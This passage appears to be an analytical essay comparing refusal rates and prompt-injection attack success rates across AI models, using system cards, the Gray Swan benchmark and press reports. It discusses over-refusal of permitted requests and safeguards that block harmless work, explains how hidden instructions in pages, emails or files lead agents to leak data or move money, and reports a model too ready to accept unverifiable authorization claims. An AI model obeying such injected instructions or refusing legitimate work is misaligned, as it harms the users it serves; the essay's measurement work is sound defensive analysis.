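Refusals can test separation by behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how several models responded to 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted but sensitive ones in a coding tool. Each request ran ten times, without the additional safeguards that Anthropic may use in its products.

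| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 fit the first view, since the model that refuses more also helps less. Mythos 5 doesn't fit it, because it refuses as often as Sonnet 5 but helps more. However, there were only 61 permitted requests, so the difference between 96.9 and 99.0 percent is little more than one request. OpenAI reports the same kind of improvement for GPT-6 Astra, which handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

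The classifiers that Anthropic adds to Fable 5.1 are less precise. Anthropic widened their safety margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable in that field, and it expects them to keep blocking some harmless work.

### Attack rates for agents that read untrusted content

Prompt injection is the clearest test of separation by channel. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an agent reads while working for someone else, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows it. The user and the attacker use different channels, but a language model receives input from both as text.

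The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark for these attacks with AI developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 results has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The attacks are meant to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or transferring money. The next table combines these results with the figures for Opus 4.6 and with older Gray Swan results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

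| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% (100 attempts) |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 0% | 0% | 0% (200 attempts) |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | not given | 78.6% (200 attempts) |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface with safeguards | not given | not given | 57.1% (200 attempts) |
| Fable 5, 2026 Gray Swan test | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% (15 attempts) |
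| Opus 5, 2026 Gray Swan test | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15 attempts) |
| Fable 5.1, 2026 Gray Swan test | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15 attempts) |

In the 2026 test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2 percent of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and in 24 to 53 percent of cases against most others.

Repeated attempts against Opus 4.6 succeed more often than a single one, but how much more often can't be calculated from the first attempt alone. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8 percent chance, eight attempts would succeed in 79 percent of cases, and 200 would almost certainly succeed. But about a fifth of the cases withstood all 200, so some situations must be far easier to exploit than others, as with the harmful requests that attackers repeat many times.

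Fable 5.1 is more resistant to attacks than Fable 5 and no less capable. The rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell from 6.5 to 1.0 percent, while performance improved on most of Anthropic's capability tests, with some of the largest gains in operating computers. This is good evidence against a strict tradeoff. However, capability tests don't measure miscalibration or side effects, so they can't show whether users could also steer the model better.

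When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. A user whose legitimate request triggers this switch gets a weaker model. The switch happened in 23 percent of the benchmark runs and about half of those involving coding. It doesn't explain the low attack rate, since attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs where Opus 4.8 took over and four of 5,471 where Fable 5.1 answered by itself.

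A single exposure score can hide that a model has become less exposed in one respect and more exposed in another. The model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 resisted instructions hidden in content better than Opus 5 did. It also refused more malicious user requests in the coding tool, but fewer when it operated a computer. Without added safeguards, it refused 85.7 percent of 112 harmful computer tasks, while Opus 5 refused 93.8 percent. Anthropic also found it somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not check.

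OpenAI's results also differ by channel. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when a user tried to override higher-priority instructions. When the attack came through material the agent was reading, 3.77 percent succeeded. The two tests used different attacks, so the channel may not account for the whole gap. Still, how well an agent resists its own user is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks in the email it reads.

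Scores from different developers are even harder to compare. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with a 31.5 percent success rate for attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, before safeguards were applied. The GPT-5.5 score comes from known attacks on one type of system, while the Opus 4.8 rate comes from 129 browser environments and an attacker that adapted to the model's responses.

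These rates are inner estimates because they count only the attacks that someone tried. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Opus 5's rate was 4.8 percent. Most of the increase probably came from the larger test rather than a change in the model. Anthropic reports no scores for models targeted in the recent competitions. Those models usually do worse on the benchmark because attackers often tailored their attacks to them. An attacker who worked specifically on Fable 5.1 might therefore succeed more often than the table shows.

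Even an agent that withstands every attack in a test may be vulnerable in other situations. Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations it will meet, up to 2.3 percent of those situations could still be vulnerable, at 95 percent confidence. Attackers can also search for the vulnerable situations instead of meeting them at random.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant that ran on Opus 4.6 and withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. Its instructions forbade it to reveal passwords, run commands or change its own files on the basis of anything in an email. Willison thinks developers' training against injection is working, but he still advises against using such an agent where an attack could cause irreversible damage. The exposure measure supports this advice, because even after 6,000 independent failures,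 the chance of success per attempt could still be 0.05 percent. If a successful attack would cost a company $10 million, the expected loss at that rate would be $5,000 for every email an attacker sends.
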